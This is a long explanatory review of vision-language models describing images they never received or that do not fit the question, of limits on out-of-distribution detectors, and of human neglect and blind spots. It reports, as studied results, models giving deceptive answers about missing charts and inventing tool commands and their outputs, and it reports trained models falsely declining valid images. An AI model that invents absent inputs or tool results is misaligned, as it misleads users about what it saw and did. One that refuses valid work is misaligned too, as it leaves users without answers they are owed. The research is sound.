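Training with only the right images made mirages almost universal. Some of that increase may come from learning to give short, direct answers, because an instruction to answer directly was alone enough to raise the released model's overall mirage rate from 45% to 90%. Learning to decline did not carry over well between situations. A model that always declined on black images still accepted most wrong images, and training with unanswerable questions about valid images did little to make models decline on invalid ones.

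These results support the second step of the argument more than the first. Teaching the connecting network to match questions with images, without the second stage, raised this model's mirage rate from 45% to 73%. Ahmed and colleagues also prove that, under a certain way of contrasting right and wrong images, a model that ignores the image cannot be optimal. But training a model with that contrast barely changed its mirage rate. The large improvement came from training the model to respond correctly to invalid images.

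Most of the remaining errors were on wrong images from the same field, which were the hardest kind in all 15 runs. Chest X-rays look much alike, while a black image looks wrong for any question. People also find these cases hard. The two human annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 such cases, compared with 13 of 140 black images. If a clinic attaches another patient's X-ray to a question about a fracture, the image may fit the question perfectly, and then nothing in the model's input could reveal the mistake.

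The method also makes models decline some valid images, which Ahmed and colleagues call false abstention. Over four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. The rate reached 44.3% in one run of another model, InternVL3-8B. Developers can adjust the trade-off between mirages and false abstentions afterwards by making the first word of a refusal more or less probable. For one version of the Qwen model, this cut false abstention from 29% to 10%, while about 10% of invalid images still produced mirages.

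TIDE always gave the models an image, even if it was only a black rectangle. Unlike a forgotten attachment, a black image still produces image tokens, so the near-perfect results on black images do not directly show how these models would respond when no image is attached.

### The developers' own figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which describes how the company tested the model before release, includes a test with missing images. During training, OpenAI had removed important content from some requests, such as the image that a question asked about, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete the task. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, with all the charts removed. It classed 87% of answers from an earlier model, o3, as deceptive, compared with 9% from gpt-5-thinking.

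The improvement did not carry over to all kinds of missing information. On AbstentionBench, which contains questions that are unanswerable or lack necessary details, gpt-5-thinking recognised 53% of the cases where it should have declined to answer, up from 44% for o3.

Nor did the improvement on missing charts last. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported these rates for two successors, with and without strict rules about the form of the answer:

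| Questions without their charts | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output rules | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output rules | 34.1% | 54% |

A strict rule such as "Only output an integer" conflicts with saying that there is no chart, and OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 prioritized the rule in such cases. This explains only part of the increase, since the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% under lenient rules. The newer card describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, while the GPT-5 card counted deceptive answers, so a change in scoring may explain part of the rise from 9% to 34%. OpenAI estimated that deception of all kinds in real use fell from 7.7% of GPT-5.1's responses to 1.6% of GPT-5.2's.

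The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) no longer include the missing charts. The card does report that GPT-5.4 asked for context much less often than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health, which the card lists as a weakness when information may be missing. The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers only unsafe requests that combine text and images.

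*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of 500 prompts that refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders. Mythos Preview avoided inventing the missing content in 93.8% of them, compared with 80.8% for Sonnet 4.6, the best earlier Claude model. Anthropic later reported 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and has since released several newer models.

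Another 500 prompts asked for work that required a tool the model did not have, such as a way to run code or read files. Earlier Claude models often made up a command and its result, much as other models describe a photo they never received. Opus 4.6 avoided this only 26.0% of the time, compared with 84.8% for Mythos Preview.

These results look much better than those on Phantom-0, but the prompts, models and scoring all differ. An unfilled placeholder such as "[paste report here]" is also easier to detect than a missing photo, because the placeholder is part of the text. Still, the figures show that current models can avoid the failure, and GPT-5.2's result shows that it can return in a later version.

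### Not noticing or not saying

OpenAI classifies its missing-chart test under deception, which it defines as an answer that misrepresents the model's own reasoning or actions. This label suggests that the model noticed the chart was missing and concealed it. Asadi and colleagues describe the same behaviour as a failure to notice the missing input.

Several results suggest that the information that an input is missing is often available to the model but does not determine its reply. Without the chart in its input, GPT-5.2 attempted an answer to 54% of the chart questions under lenient rules and 88.8% under strict ones. So for roughly a third of the questions, it could respond to the chart's absence but did not when the rules discouraged it.

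Ahmed and colleagues found something similar when they instructed the released Qwen model to decline if the image did not support the question. Its mirage rate on invalid images fell from 45% to 7%, but it also declined 38% of the valid images. The instruction had a much stronger effect on invalid images, whereas a model that could not tell the two groups apart would have declined equally often in both. The model could therefore already distinguish many of the invalid images, though not reliably.

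After training with black images, the model declined every black image and no valid ones. This is even clearer evidence that it had the information to tell them apart. But it does not prove that the released model already treated a black image as a sign that something was wrong, because training may have taught the model to make that connection.

Other results fit less well with the idea that models detect missing images but don't report them. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell when it was told that the images were missing, which should have made little difference if it had already detected this. In the reasoning that models wrote before answering, Asadi and colleagues found descriptions of image details and often no mention of the shortcuts that could have produced the answer. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer, so this is only weak evidence that the models hadn't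 detected the missing images.

A probe could detect that the image is missing even if the model does not use that information in its answer, so a probe alone would not be conclusive. A more informative experiment would change the part of the hidden states that the probe relies on and check whether the model became more or less likely to mention the missing image. An easier experiment would ask the model whether it had received an image, both before and after it described one. If it correctly answered no beforehand but still gave a description when the question called for one, the model would mostly be failing to report the missing image rather than failing to detect it.

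For images that are missing or black, the present evidence fits best with a usable signal that the wording of a request can easily outweigh. Training and instructions can strengthen its effect. For a plausible image of the wrong patient, there may be no signal to strengthen, and some systems therefore use a separate detector to compare the image with the question before the model answers. (Some blind patients also describe scenes that they cannot see, which a later section compares with mirages.)

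### Gaps in text

The same problem is easier to study with missing text, because researchers can delete a known line and ask the model to find the gap. *AbsenceBench* (2025) does this with poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The model has to list the missing lines, and its input contains everything it needs to do so, because it receives both the original document and a copy with some lines removed.

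Models of that time were good at finding an unusual sentence inserted into a long document, but much worse at finding lines deleted from one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best, scored 69.6% on documents that averaged about 5,000 tokens. The score combines the share of deleted lines the model found with the share of its reported lines that were missing.

The researchers' explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. For each token, the model computes a "query" and compares it with a "key" for every earlier token. The better the match, the more information it takes from that token. A deleted line has no keys in the edited copy for a query to match, whereas an inserted sentence does. To find the deletion, the model has to check each line of the original for a counterpart in the copy. When the researchers put a placeholder in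 place of each deleted line, scores rose by about 36% on average, as expected if this explanation is right.

A missing photo similarly provides no image tokens to attend to, whereas a black rectangle does. This may make the photo's absence harder to use, but the absence is still detectable. A token's attention weights add up to one, so without image tokens, the weight they would have received goes to other tokens and changes the numbers the model computes. OpenAI's improvement with GPT-5 suggests that training can teach a model to respond to such changes.

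If a model has both versions of a document and can run code, it can use an ordinary file-comparison program to find every deleted line. Usually, though, it receives only the shortened version. A contract that jumps from page 4 to page 6 still shows that something is missing, but if someone deletes one clause and renumbers the rest, the contract looks complete.

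## What out-of-distribution detectors can and cannot flag

Developers can run an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector alongside a model to score how much each input differs from the training data. When the score crosses a threshold, the system can decline to answer or pass the input to a person. Such a detector might stop a blank scan or a holiday photo from reaching a model that reads X-rays. But because it tests only whether an input is unfamiliar, it can miss familiar inputs that the model misperceives.

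### How detectors score an input

Suppose a network sorts photos into cats, dogs and horses. It turns each photo into a representation z and computes from z one number per class, called a logit and written ℓ_c for class c. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_c = exp(ℓ_c) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Most detectors use the probabilities, the logits or z. The last one in the table uses a separate generative model, which learns a probability distribution over whole inputs x.

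| Score | Formula | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest p_c | low |
| Maximum logit | largest ℓ_c | low |
| Energy | −log Σ_c exp(ℓ_c) | high |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest (z − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ_c) over all classes c | high |
| Nearest neighbours | distance from z to the k-th closest training representation | high |
| Likelihood | log p(x) | low |

The maximum softmax probability, the network's confidence in its answer, depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 10, 5 and 5 therefore give the same top probability, 98.7%, as logits of 5, 0 and 0. The energy score differs between the two cases (−10.01 and −5.01), which helps if unfamiliar photos produce weaker logits for every class. In the Mahalanobis distance, μ_c is the average representation of the training photos in class c. The matrix C describes how much representations normally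 vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for less in directions with more variation.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the maximum softmax probability is still highly competitive with newer scores.

Researchers usually report two measures, one of which is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a value below 50% means the detector scores the familiar input as more suspicious more often than not.

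The other measure, FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", but the "positives" here are the familiar inputs, so the measure is the rate at which the detector misses unfamiliar ones. A detector that guesses has a miss rate of 95%. At this threshold the detector also wrongly flags 5% of familiar inputs, which can still be a lot. If 10 of 1,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the miss rate is 40%, the detector catches six of them and also flags about 50 familiar inputs.

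### Results on near and far inputs

A detector's performance depends on how far the unfamiliar inputs are from the training data. Far inputs differ in both content and style, such as colour photos when the training set was handwritten digits. Near inputs share the style and have similar content. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang and colleagues added a stricter test called adjacent detection. They leave some classes of a data set out of training and use them as the unfamiliar inputs. A detector for a network trained on happy and sad faces might then have to flag an angry face, possibly of the same person.

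In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), the same team and two other researchers (Yang, Kar and colleagues) measured both extremes. They trained networks on 11 data sets that each cover a single subject, such as satellite images, plant leaves or colon tissue. The unfamiliar inputs were either classes left out of the same data set or entirely different pictures, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. The table gives averages over ten of the data sets for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

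| Score | Missed, left-out classes | Missed, different pictures | AUROC, left-out classes | AUROC, different pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 62% | 39% | 78% | 87% |
| Energy | 65% | 41% | 78% | 88% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 60% | 16% | 78% | 94% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64% | 26% | 76% | 91% |

All four scores missed about 60% or more of the images from the left-out classes. They did better on pictures of a different kind, but a miss rate of 39% is high for telling a satellite image from a handwritten digit. Training on a broader set of images does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photos, and found that logit-based scores missed over 60% of unfamiliar inputs on average.

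### House numbers that score as more likely than the training photos

Likelihood scores can fail badly as out-of-distribution detectors, even though they seem the most natural choice because generative models are meant to learn which inputs are probable. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a model that computes an exact probability density for any picture, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photos of house numbers from the SVHN collection.

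They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model would need to encode each colour value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. Glow therefore gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photo, even though it had trained on CIFAR-10.

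*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 10% for this pair. Reversing the detector's verdicts would improve results for this pair but worsen them for others, because a Glow model trained on house numbers does not rate CIFAR-10 photos as more likely. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same failure, and averaging five Glow models changed almost nothing. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits, so a likelihood detector would accept a blank image more readily than any real photo.

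Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to the spread of the data. Under a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, data with mean 0 and variance v has an average log density of a constant minus v/2, so data that varies less than the training data scores higher. House numbers have about the same average colours as CIFAR-10 photos but vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicts the reversal whatever parameter values the model learns.

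A later experiment suggests that spread is only a small part of the explanation. Kim and Yoon added random noise to the house numbers and found that detection became almost perfect once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. If colour values run from 0 to 1, noise at that level adds 0.0001 to each value's variance. According to figures from Nalisnick and colleagues, the two collections differ in variance by around 0.01, a hundred times as much, so the noisy house numbers still varied less than the photos.

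Kim and Yoon prefer an explanation based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable data are. For any data set and any model,

average bits needed = entropy of the data + penalty for the mismatch between data and model

A Glow model trained on house numbers encodes them in 2.06 bits, so their entropy is at most 2.06 bits. A model trained on CIFAR-10 uses 2.39 bits for the same images, so at least 0.33 bits are a penalty for the mismatch between the model and the images. A detector requires such a penalty, but house numbers are so much simpler than CIFAR-10 photos that they still take fewer bits in total. Slight noise is hard to predict, so adding it to the house numbers raises their entropy sharply and removes this advantage.

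A model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high likelihoods to pictures of house numbers but never generates them. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains this by distinguishing density from probability, which is density times volume. In the paper's three-dimensional example, a model puts most of its probability on a flat disc and a tiny share on a thin needle some distance away. If the needle has 1% of the probability, and both shapes are a thousand times as wide in their long directions as in their thin ones, the density at the centre of the needle is about ten times that of the disc. Even so, only one sample in a hundred comes from the needle. Simple pictures, such as those of house numbers, correspond to the needle because they can vary in fewer ways.

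*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes these failures to errors in the model's density estimate. The two accounts are compatible, since a model can badly overestimate the density in a region of tiny volume with almost no increase in training loss.

The bias towards simple pictures goes well beyond this pair of collections. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test photos by the density that several kinds of network assigned them. Photos that compress to smaller JPEG files mostly ranked higher, with a correlation of 0.90 for one model. They also trained new models on a single photo that the original models had rated least likely. These models ranked the test photos in nearly the same order as models trained on the full collection, with correlations between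 0.84 and 0.96. Training on one cluttered photo can hardly have made smooth pictures familiar, so these scores must largely measure simplicity. DINOv2 was an exception, which Lu and colleagues attribute to its training on much larger images.

Researchers have proposed many fixes. Some divide the likelihood by the likelihood from a second model trained on backgrounds, and others subtract a measure of the picture's complexity. Kamkari and colleagues accept an input only if its density is high and the model also allows it to vary in many directions. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reproduced the reversal and found that it disappeared in a variant with perturbed labels.

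Kim and Yoon's repair adds noise to each picture before computing its likelihood, and adds more when the picture is less similar to stored training examples. It worked about as well when they scored the noise alone. In that version, all the information about familiarity comes from a separate pretrained network that compares the picture with the stored examples, and the likelihood only converts the amount of noise back into a score.

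### Detecting that familiar features are missing

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that out-of-distribution scores based on logits mainly register the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A classifier learns features that help it recognise its classes, such as a snout or a wheel. A photo of an unknown object activates fewer of these features, so the logits fall and the detector flags the photo. The object's new features may not affect the score at all.

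Researchers trained a network on six CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features exceeded a set level of activity for each photo. Photos from the six classes activated about ten features on average, compared with six for photos from the other four classes. In another experiment, they blurred the main object in each photo and recorded which features changed, to identify the features that respond to the object. The loss of activity in features that normally respond to familiar objects explained almost all the variation in novelty scores.

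The hypothesis also led to three predictions:

- **Choice of score:** The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, because it counts only features relevant to a class. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 88%, compared with 60%.
- **Hidden objects:** Covering a familiar object should cause false alarms. When the researchers blurred the familiar objects, AUROC fell from 67% to 54%.
- **Extra classes:** Training on more classes should help, because the network learns more features. Adding 80 classes to a network with ten raised AUROC from 76% to 89%.

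The first prediction has held up less well than the others. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, the Mahalanobis distance matched the maximum softmax probability on left-out classes and clearly beat it on different pictures. Those networks were pretrained on a large, general photo collection, which may have given them features that respond to more than their own classes.

If the hypothesis is right, a detector will miss a new object that appears beside a familiar one. A dog in the foreground activates the dog features and keeps the top logit high, whatever else is in the photo. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately, although the object finder would then have to detect the new object. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for a related failure, in which a classifier confidently mistakes new classes for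 the known ones they closely resemble.

Dietterich and Guyer compare this with a 1970 experiment on kittens raised in surroundings with only vertical or only horizontal stripes. The kittens later played with a rod when it was held parallel to the stripes they had grown up with and ignored it when it was held in the other direction.

### Uncertain, unusual and unfamiliar

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that scores based on logits measure how unsure a network is about which known class to choose, while distances measure how unusual its representation of the input is. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source than the training data, and using either to decide that often gives the wrong answer.

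In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks and then received photos of dogs. It had never needed features that separate dogs from cats, so it represented the two almost identically. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, barely better than guessing. Detectors can make the opposite error with ImageNet photos that contain several objects. These photos are familiar, but the network is rightly unsure which object to name, and its scores separate them from unfamiliar photos with an AUROC of only about 60%.

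They also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its uncertainty scores failed to flag over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, SNLI, has the same task with different sentences, so BART may well have answered many of its questions correctly. For the people who run a system, a miss matters only when the answer is wrong, and a benchmark that measures only whether inputs are unfamiliar does not show how often that happens.

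Li and colleagues tried the common remedies as well:

- Training a classifier to be unsure about sample outliers improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.
- An extra "none of these" class caught only inputs similar to the examples used to train it.
- Measuring how uncertain a network is about its own parameters became less useful as training data grew, because that uncertainty shrinks even if unfamiliar inputs remain just as common.
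- Larger networks helped slowly. They trained a simple program on familiar and unfamiliar examples to find the best separation that a network's representations allow. Even for the largest network, it fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on difficult inputs.

Knowing the exact distribution of familiar data would not be enough either. In their example, familiar numbers follow a normal distribution with mean 0, unfamiliar numbers follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers assigns −3 and 3 the same density, although −3 is far more likely to be familiar. Ranking numbers by this density gives an AUROC of 86%. Treating larger numbers as more likely to be unfamiliar gives 92%, the best possible result. But choosing that rule requires knowing that unfamiliar numbers tend to be larger.

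The criticism is strongest against the idea that one detector could catch every kind of unfamiliar input. If developers know which unfamiliar inputs to expect, such as photos from a particular faulty camera, they can train a detector on examples. Even an imperfect general detector can be useful if checking its alarms takes little effort.

### Failures that follow from what training discards

Some failures follow mathematically from how a network learns. The label-blindness theorem, from *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, concerns detectors built on networks that train without labels, for example by predicting how far someone has rotated a picture. It has three premises:

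- The input x consists of two statistically independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
- The answer y to the training task depends only on x₁.
- Training finds a representation z that is sufficient for the task and minimises I(x; z) − β I(z; y), where β sets how much predicting the answer is worth relative to keeping the representation small.

The minimal representation z contains no information about x₂, that is, I(x₂; z) = 0. The main reason is that x₁ and x₂ are independent, so I(x; z) is at least I(x₁; z) + I(x₂; z). Any information about x₂ therefore increases I(x; z) without helping to predict y, and the minimal representation leaves it out.

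Suppose x₂ is a person's facial expression and the training task is about rotation. If the expression is independent of everything the task uses, no detector built on z can flag an expression missing from the training photos. Yang and colleagues also prove that choosing the training photos by expression would not help, because that choice gives no information about x₁.

The researchers held back a quarter of the classes in datasets of faces, cars and food. The table shows AUROC for three detectors. SimCLR trains without labels by matching altered copies of the same picture, and CLIPN uses a network that learned from captioned images.

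| Detector | Facial expressions | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, maximum softmax probability | 71% | 69% | 79% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52% | 53% | 61% |
| CLIPN, best of three scores on cars and food | 44% | 81% | 85% |

On the facial expressions, SimCLR's detector missed 95% of the left-out classes, the same rate as guessing. The labelled classifier did better but still missed 88%. CLIPN did well on cars and food, whose names are common in captions. Captions that mention anger are less useful for reading faces because some of them describe pictures of fists. Yang and colleagues suggest adding a few labels to unlabelled training, but they did not test how many would be enough.

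A network trained without labels may discard the features that separate the classes. *Domain Feature Collapse* applies the same mathematics to classifiers trained with labels, which may discard everything else, including what separates an X-ray from a handwritten digit. When every training picture is a chest X-ray, the fact that it is an X-ray does not help to distinguish one disease from another. If the features that identify the domain, x_d, are independent of those that identify the disease, the same kind of compression gives I(x_d; z) = 0, which means that the representation z retains no information about x_d.

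DINOv2, which had trained on a wide range of images, missed only 0.9% of the pictures from other domains when the researchers used it unchanged with a nearest-neighbour score. After further training on the single-subject data sets, it missed 25% of them, although its miss rate on left-out classes fell from 80% to 62%. The further training had made its representations more useful for telling the classes apart but less useful for recognising the domain.

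The collapse was only partial, however, since a detector with no remaining information about the domain would have missed 95%. The theorem's weakest premise is that training compresses as far as possible, which ordinary training does not guarantee. Ramos found that many image encoders keep traces of how a photo was processed, which also suggests that networks retain plenty of information their task does not need. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the lost information directly, and that a detector may also fail to use information that is present.

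Losing only part of this information can still make a detector unreliable. Suppose half of the inputs are unfamiliar, so one bit is enough to tell whether a given input is unfamiliar. By Fano's inequality, the uncertainty about whether the detector is wrong is at least one bit minus the information the representation provides. If the representation provides half a bit, the error rate is at least 11%. The minimum rises to 32% with a tenth of a bit and 44% with a hundredth, close to the 50% error rate of random guessing.

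The repair in *Domain Feature Collapse* uses two representations. First, an unchanged DINOv2 measures each picture's distance to its 50th-nearest training picture and rejects the picture if that distance exceeds a limit that 99% of training pictures fall within. A detector based on the trained classifier then checks the rest. With ResNet-50 and a nearest-neighbour score in the second step, the miss rate for pictures from outside the domain fell from 26% to 2.5%. It stayed at 64% for classes left out of training, as expected, because those pictures belong to the domain.

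The first step needs a clean training set. A collection of rock photos contained outliers such as a marble countertop, which pushed the limit so high that 52.5% of the pictures that should have been rejected still got through. Lowering the share of training pictures that must pass from 99% to 98% cut this to 28%, but also rejected more real rocks. The paper's abstract illustrates the original problem with a colon-tissue classifier that had a 53% miss rate on handwritten digits, but the detailed results list 53% as the average over eight collections and 38% as the rate for digits alone.

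### Limits on any detector

The two theorems depend on what a network discards, but other limits apply even to a detector that receives the original input. Zhang and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which unfamiliar inputs will occur. To be useful, a detector must accept most familiar inputs. If it learned from familiar data alone, the unfamiliar inputs could all be among those it accepts.

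Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also limits detection. In the example with the two normal distributions, a number such as 1 could equally well have come from either, so the best possible AUROC stays at 92% no matter how much data is available. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and others used learning theory to prove that detection cannot be learned in several general settings, and they also found conditions under which it can. No detector is therefore guaranteed to work in every case, but detectors with a narrower purpose may still work.

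Yang and colleagues argue that most real systems cannot rule out overlap. A collection of diseases assembled today contains no future diseases, and a new disease may look much like a known one on a scan. They give Second World War aircraft as an exception, since no new types will appear.

### Unfamiliar inputs and imperceptible ones

Unfamiliarity and imperceptibility can each occur without the other. An input is unfamiliar to a system if it, or its representation, is rare in the training data. A detail is imperceptible if the encoder has erased it.

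| | The representation keeps the detail | The encoder erases the detail |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | An ordinary photo of a dog | A medicine label that loses its decimal point |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A blank image | A new warning symbol too small to survive shrinking |

A good detector can flag the blank image. It will rightly accept the medicine label, because such labels are common in the clinic's data, and the model will then misread the dose. A detector should flag the new symbol because it is unfamiliar, but it cannot if the shrunken image is identical to a shrunken image of an ordinary label.

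Counting letters does not fit neatly into the table, because tokens encode spelling only indirectly. People have discussed the number of r's in "strawberry" for years, so a detector of unusual inputs has no basis for flagging the question. Rows of repeated letters are an even clearer case. Lu and colleagues report that language models give repetitive text a high likelihood, so a likelihood detector would probably rate the longest rows among the most ordinary text. Yet Dai and Fan found that every model they tested eventually miscounted as such rows got longer.

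Whether a blank image is easy to detect depends on the method. A program can catch one by checking whether all its pixels have the same value, and a model with the right training can decline every black image. But Glow assigned flat images the highest likelihoods of all. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found a similar problem in recordings of brain activity, where segments with completely flat channels had high likelihoods. A flat channel can mean a loose electrode, so the likelihood score misses a fault that a simple check would catch.

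Loss of detail can even make an input seem more normal. In the same study, the researchers resampled the recordings, which made them look smoother. The resampled recordings had higher likelihoods than the originals, and the most heavily altered ones had the highest. A clinic that used low likelihood to flag degraded recordings would be least likely to flag the worst ones.

Scores that fall when familiar features are missing tend to be more useful for flagging objects the model perceives poorly. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred familiar objects, the logits fell and the detector confused them with new ones. They counted this as a false alarm because the objects belonged to known classes, but it would be a correct warning for someone who wants to know whether the model has perceived an object properly. The detector gives this warning only if the blur weakens features that the classifier uses.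 Losing a decimal point from an otherwise sharp label might barely change those features.

Poor conditions often make an input both unusual and hard to perceive, as with a very dark photo or a badly garbled recording. In such cases a detector can usefully stand in for a test of perception. How well it works depends on how often the two properties occur together in a system's real inputs, which AUROC on unfamiliar classes does not measure. To find out, developers would have to compare the detector's alarms with the model's errors, including those on familiar inputs.

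## Neglect and unnoticed blindness in people, compared with models

People also fail to notice gaps in what they perceive. Everyone has a small blind spot in each eye, and most people never discover it on their own. After a stroke, some patients lose half or all of their sight but maintain that they see normally. Neurologists call patients' unawareness of their own deficits anosognosia. AI researchers have borrowed the word, but it covers conditions with different causes, which resemble different failures in models.

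### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

The normal blind spot is the patch of the retina where the optic nerve leaves the eye. It has no light-sensitive cells, and it hides an area about 4 to 5 degrees across, at least eight times the width of the full moon. Each eye sees what the other misses when both are open. With one eye closed, the gap seems to be filled with whatever surrounds it, such as wallpaper.

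Hemianopia is the loss of half the field of view. Signals from the left half of a scene travel from both eyes to the back of the right side of the brain, so damage there can leave a person blind to everything left of the point they are looking at.

Hemispatial neglect is a disorder of attention that usually follows damage to the right side of the brain. The patient then ignores things on the left, even though the eyes and early vision may work. *The Effect of Stimulus Duration and Motor Response in Hemispatial Neglect* (Jelsone-Swain, Smith and Baylis, 2012) gives examples of patients who shave only one side of the face or colour in only one side of a picture.

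Some patients have both hemianopia and neglect, and a bedside test can fail to distinguish them because either can make a patient miss a finger wiggling on the left. *Hemispatial visual inattention masquerading as hemianopia* (Kooistra and Heilman, 1989) describes a woman who seemed blind in the left half of her view when she looked straight ahead or to the left. The defect lessened when she turned her eyes to the right. The blind area in hemianopia moves with the eyes, so this suggested that she was failing to attend to the space on her left.

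In Anton syndrome, a patient who is blind from damage to both sides of the visual cortex denies being blind and describes things that are not there. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* (Zukić, Sinanović and colleagues, 2014) reports on a 76-year-old man who lost his sight after two strokes. He asked someone to open a door that was already wide open, could not find the doctor's outstretched hand, and gave a completely wrong description of the doctor's appearance. His brain showed no electrical response to visual stimuli, yet he insisted that he could see.

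### What neglect patients still process

In 1978 Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two Milan patients with left neglect to imagine standing in the city's cathedral square and to describe it from memory. When the patients imagined facing the cathedral, they mostly named buildings on their right. When they then imagined looking back across the square from the cathedral, they named buildings they had left out before and omitted many they had just listed. They evidently remembered both sides of the square, but from each viewpoint they reported mainly one. The task did not involve sight, so poor vision cannot explain the omissions.

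In 1988, John Marshall and Peter Halligan showed a woman with left neglect two drawings of a house, identical except for flames coming from the left side of one. She said the drawings were the same, but when asked which house she would rather live in, she consistently chose the one that was not burning. Her brain had apparently registered the fire without her being aware of it.

The results were less clear when Bisiach and Maria Luisa Rusconi repeated the experiment with four patients in 1990. Two of the patients consistently preferred the burning house. A consistent preference for either house suggests that the brain registered some difference between the drawings, but choosing the burning one does little to suggest that it registered danger.

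When asked whether an X had appeared on a screen, an earlier patient with neglect answered "no" faster when she overlooked an X on the left than when there was no X, as if her brain had detected it and she had then denied it. Jelsone-Swain and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 other neglect patients. These patients took about as long to answer in both cases, so the experiment found no sign that their brains had detected the Xs they missed. But each version of the task had only about five patients, too few to rule out a modest difference.

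An experiment described in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023) gives better evidence that patients can perceive what they neglect. Neglect patients had to find lines scattered over a page. They missed fewer lines on the left when they erased each line they found than when they crossed it out with a pen. Erasing cleared the right side of the page, leaving less there to capture their attention. The lines on the left were the same in both conditions, so the patients could see some that they would otherwise have missed.

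### Trusting what the brain fills in

*Humans treat unreliable filled-in percepts as more real than veridical ones* (Ehinger, Häusser and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people allow for their blind spots. Participants saw two striped discs, one on each side, and chose the one with unbroken stripes. Some discs had a small patch in the middle where the stripes ran the other way. Special glasses showed each disc to only one eye, so the researchers could place the middle of a disc in that eye's blind spot. Any patch there disappeared, and the participant saw unbroken stripes.

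When both discs looked unbroken, the better choice was the one outside the blind spot, because only the other could be hiding a patch. Yet over four experiments, participants were about 14% more likely to choose the disc in the blind spot. In a fifth, the researchers asked them to choose the disc with the patch, and they tended to choose the one outside the blind spot. They were therefore treating the filled-in stripes as the better example of unbroken stripes, rather than simply favouring the disc in the blind spot.

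The participants' choices did not depend on whether a disc in the blind spot had a patch. The argument about lost differences predicts this, because the eye sends no signal from the patch. But the choices did depend on which disc was in the blind spot, so the brain must have had some information about where the gap was. That information did not make the participants more cautious.

Ehinger and colleagues suggest that the brain may predict what each part of the view contains and check the prediction against signals from the eye. The eye sends no signals from the blind spot that could contradict the prediction, so the filled-in stripes might seem unusually free of noise. The researchers call this explanation speculative.

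People are also overconfident about a second natural gap, according to *Filling-in of the foveal rod scotoma and confidence preference for central vision*. The very centre of the retina lacks the cells that work in dim light, and the brain fills in what is missing there too. By contrast, *Low confidence for perceptual completion of partially occluded objects* reports that when one object visibly covers part of another, people have little confidence in what they infer about the hidden part. The object in front shows them that something is missing, much as a placeholder in a text does.

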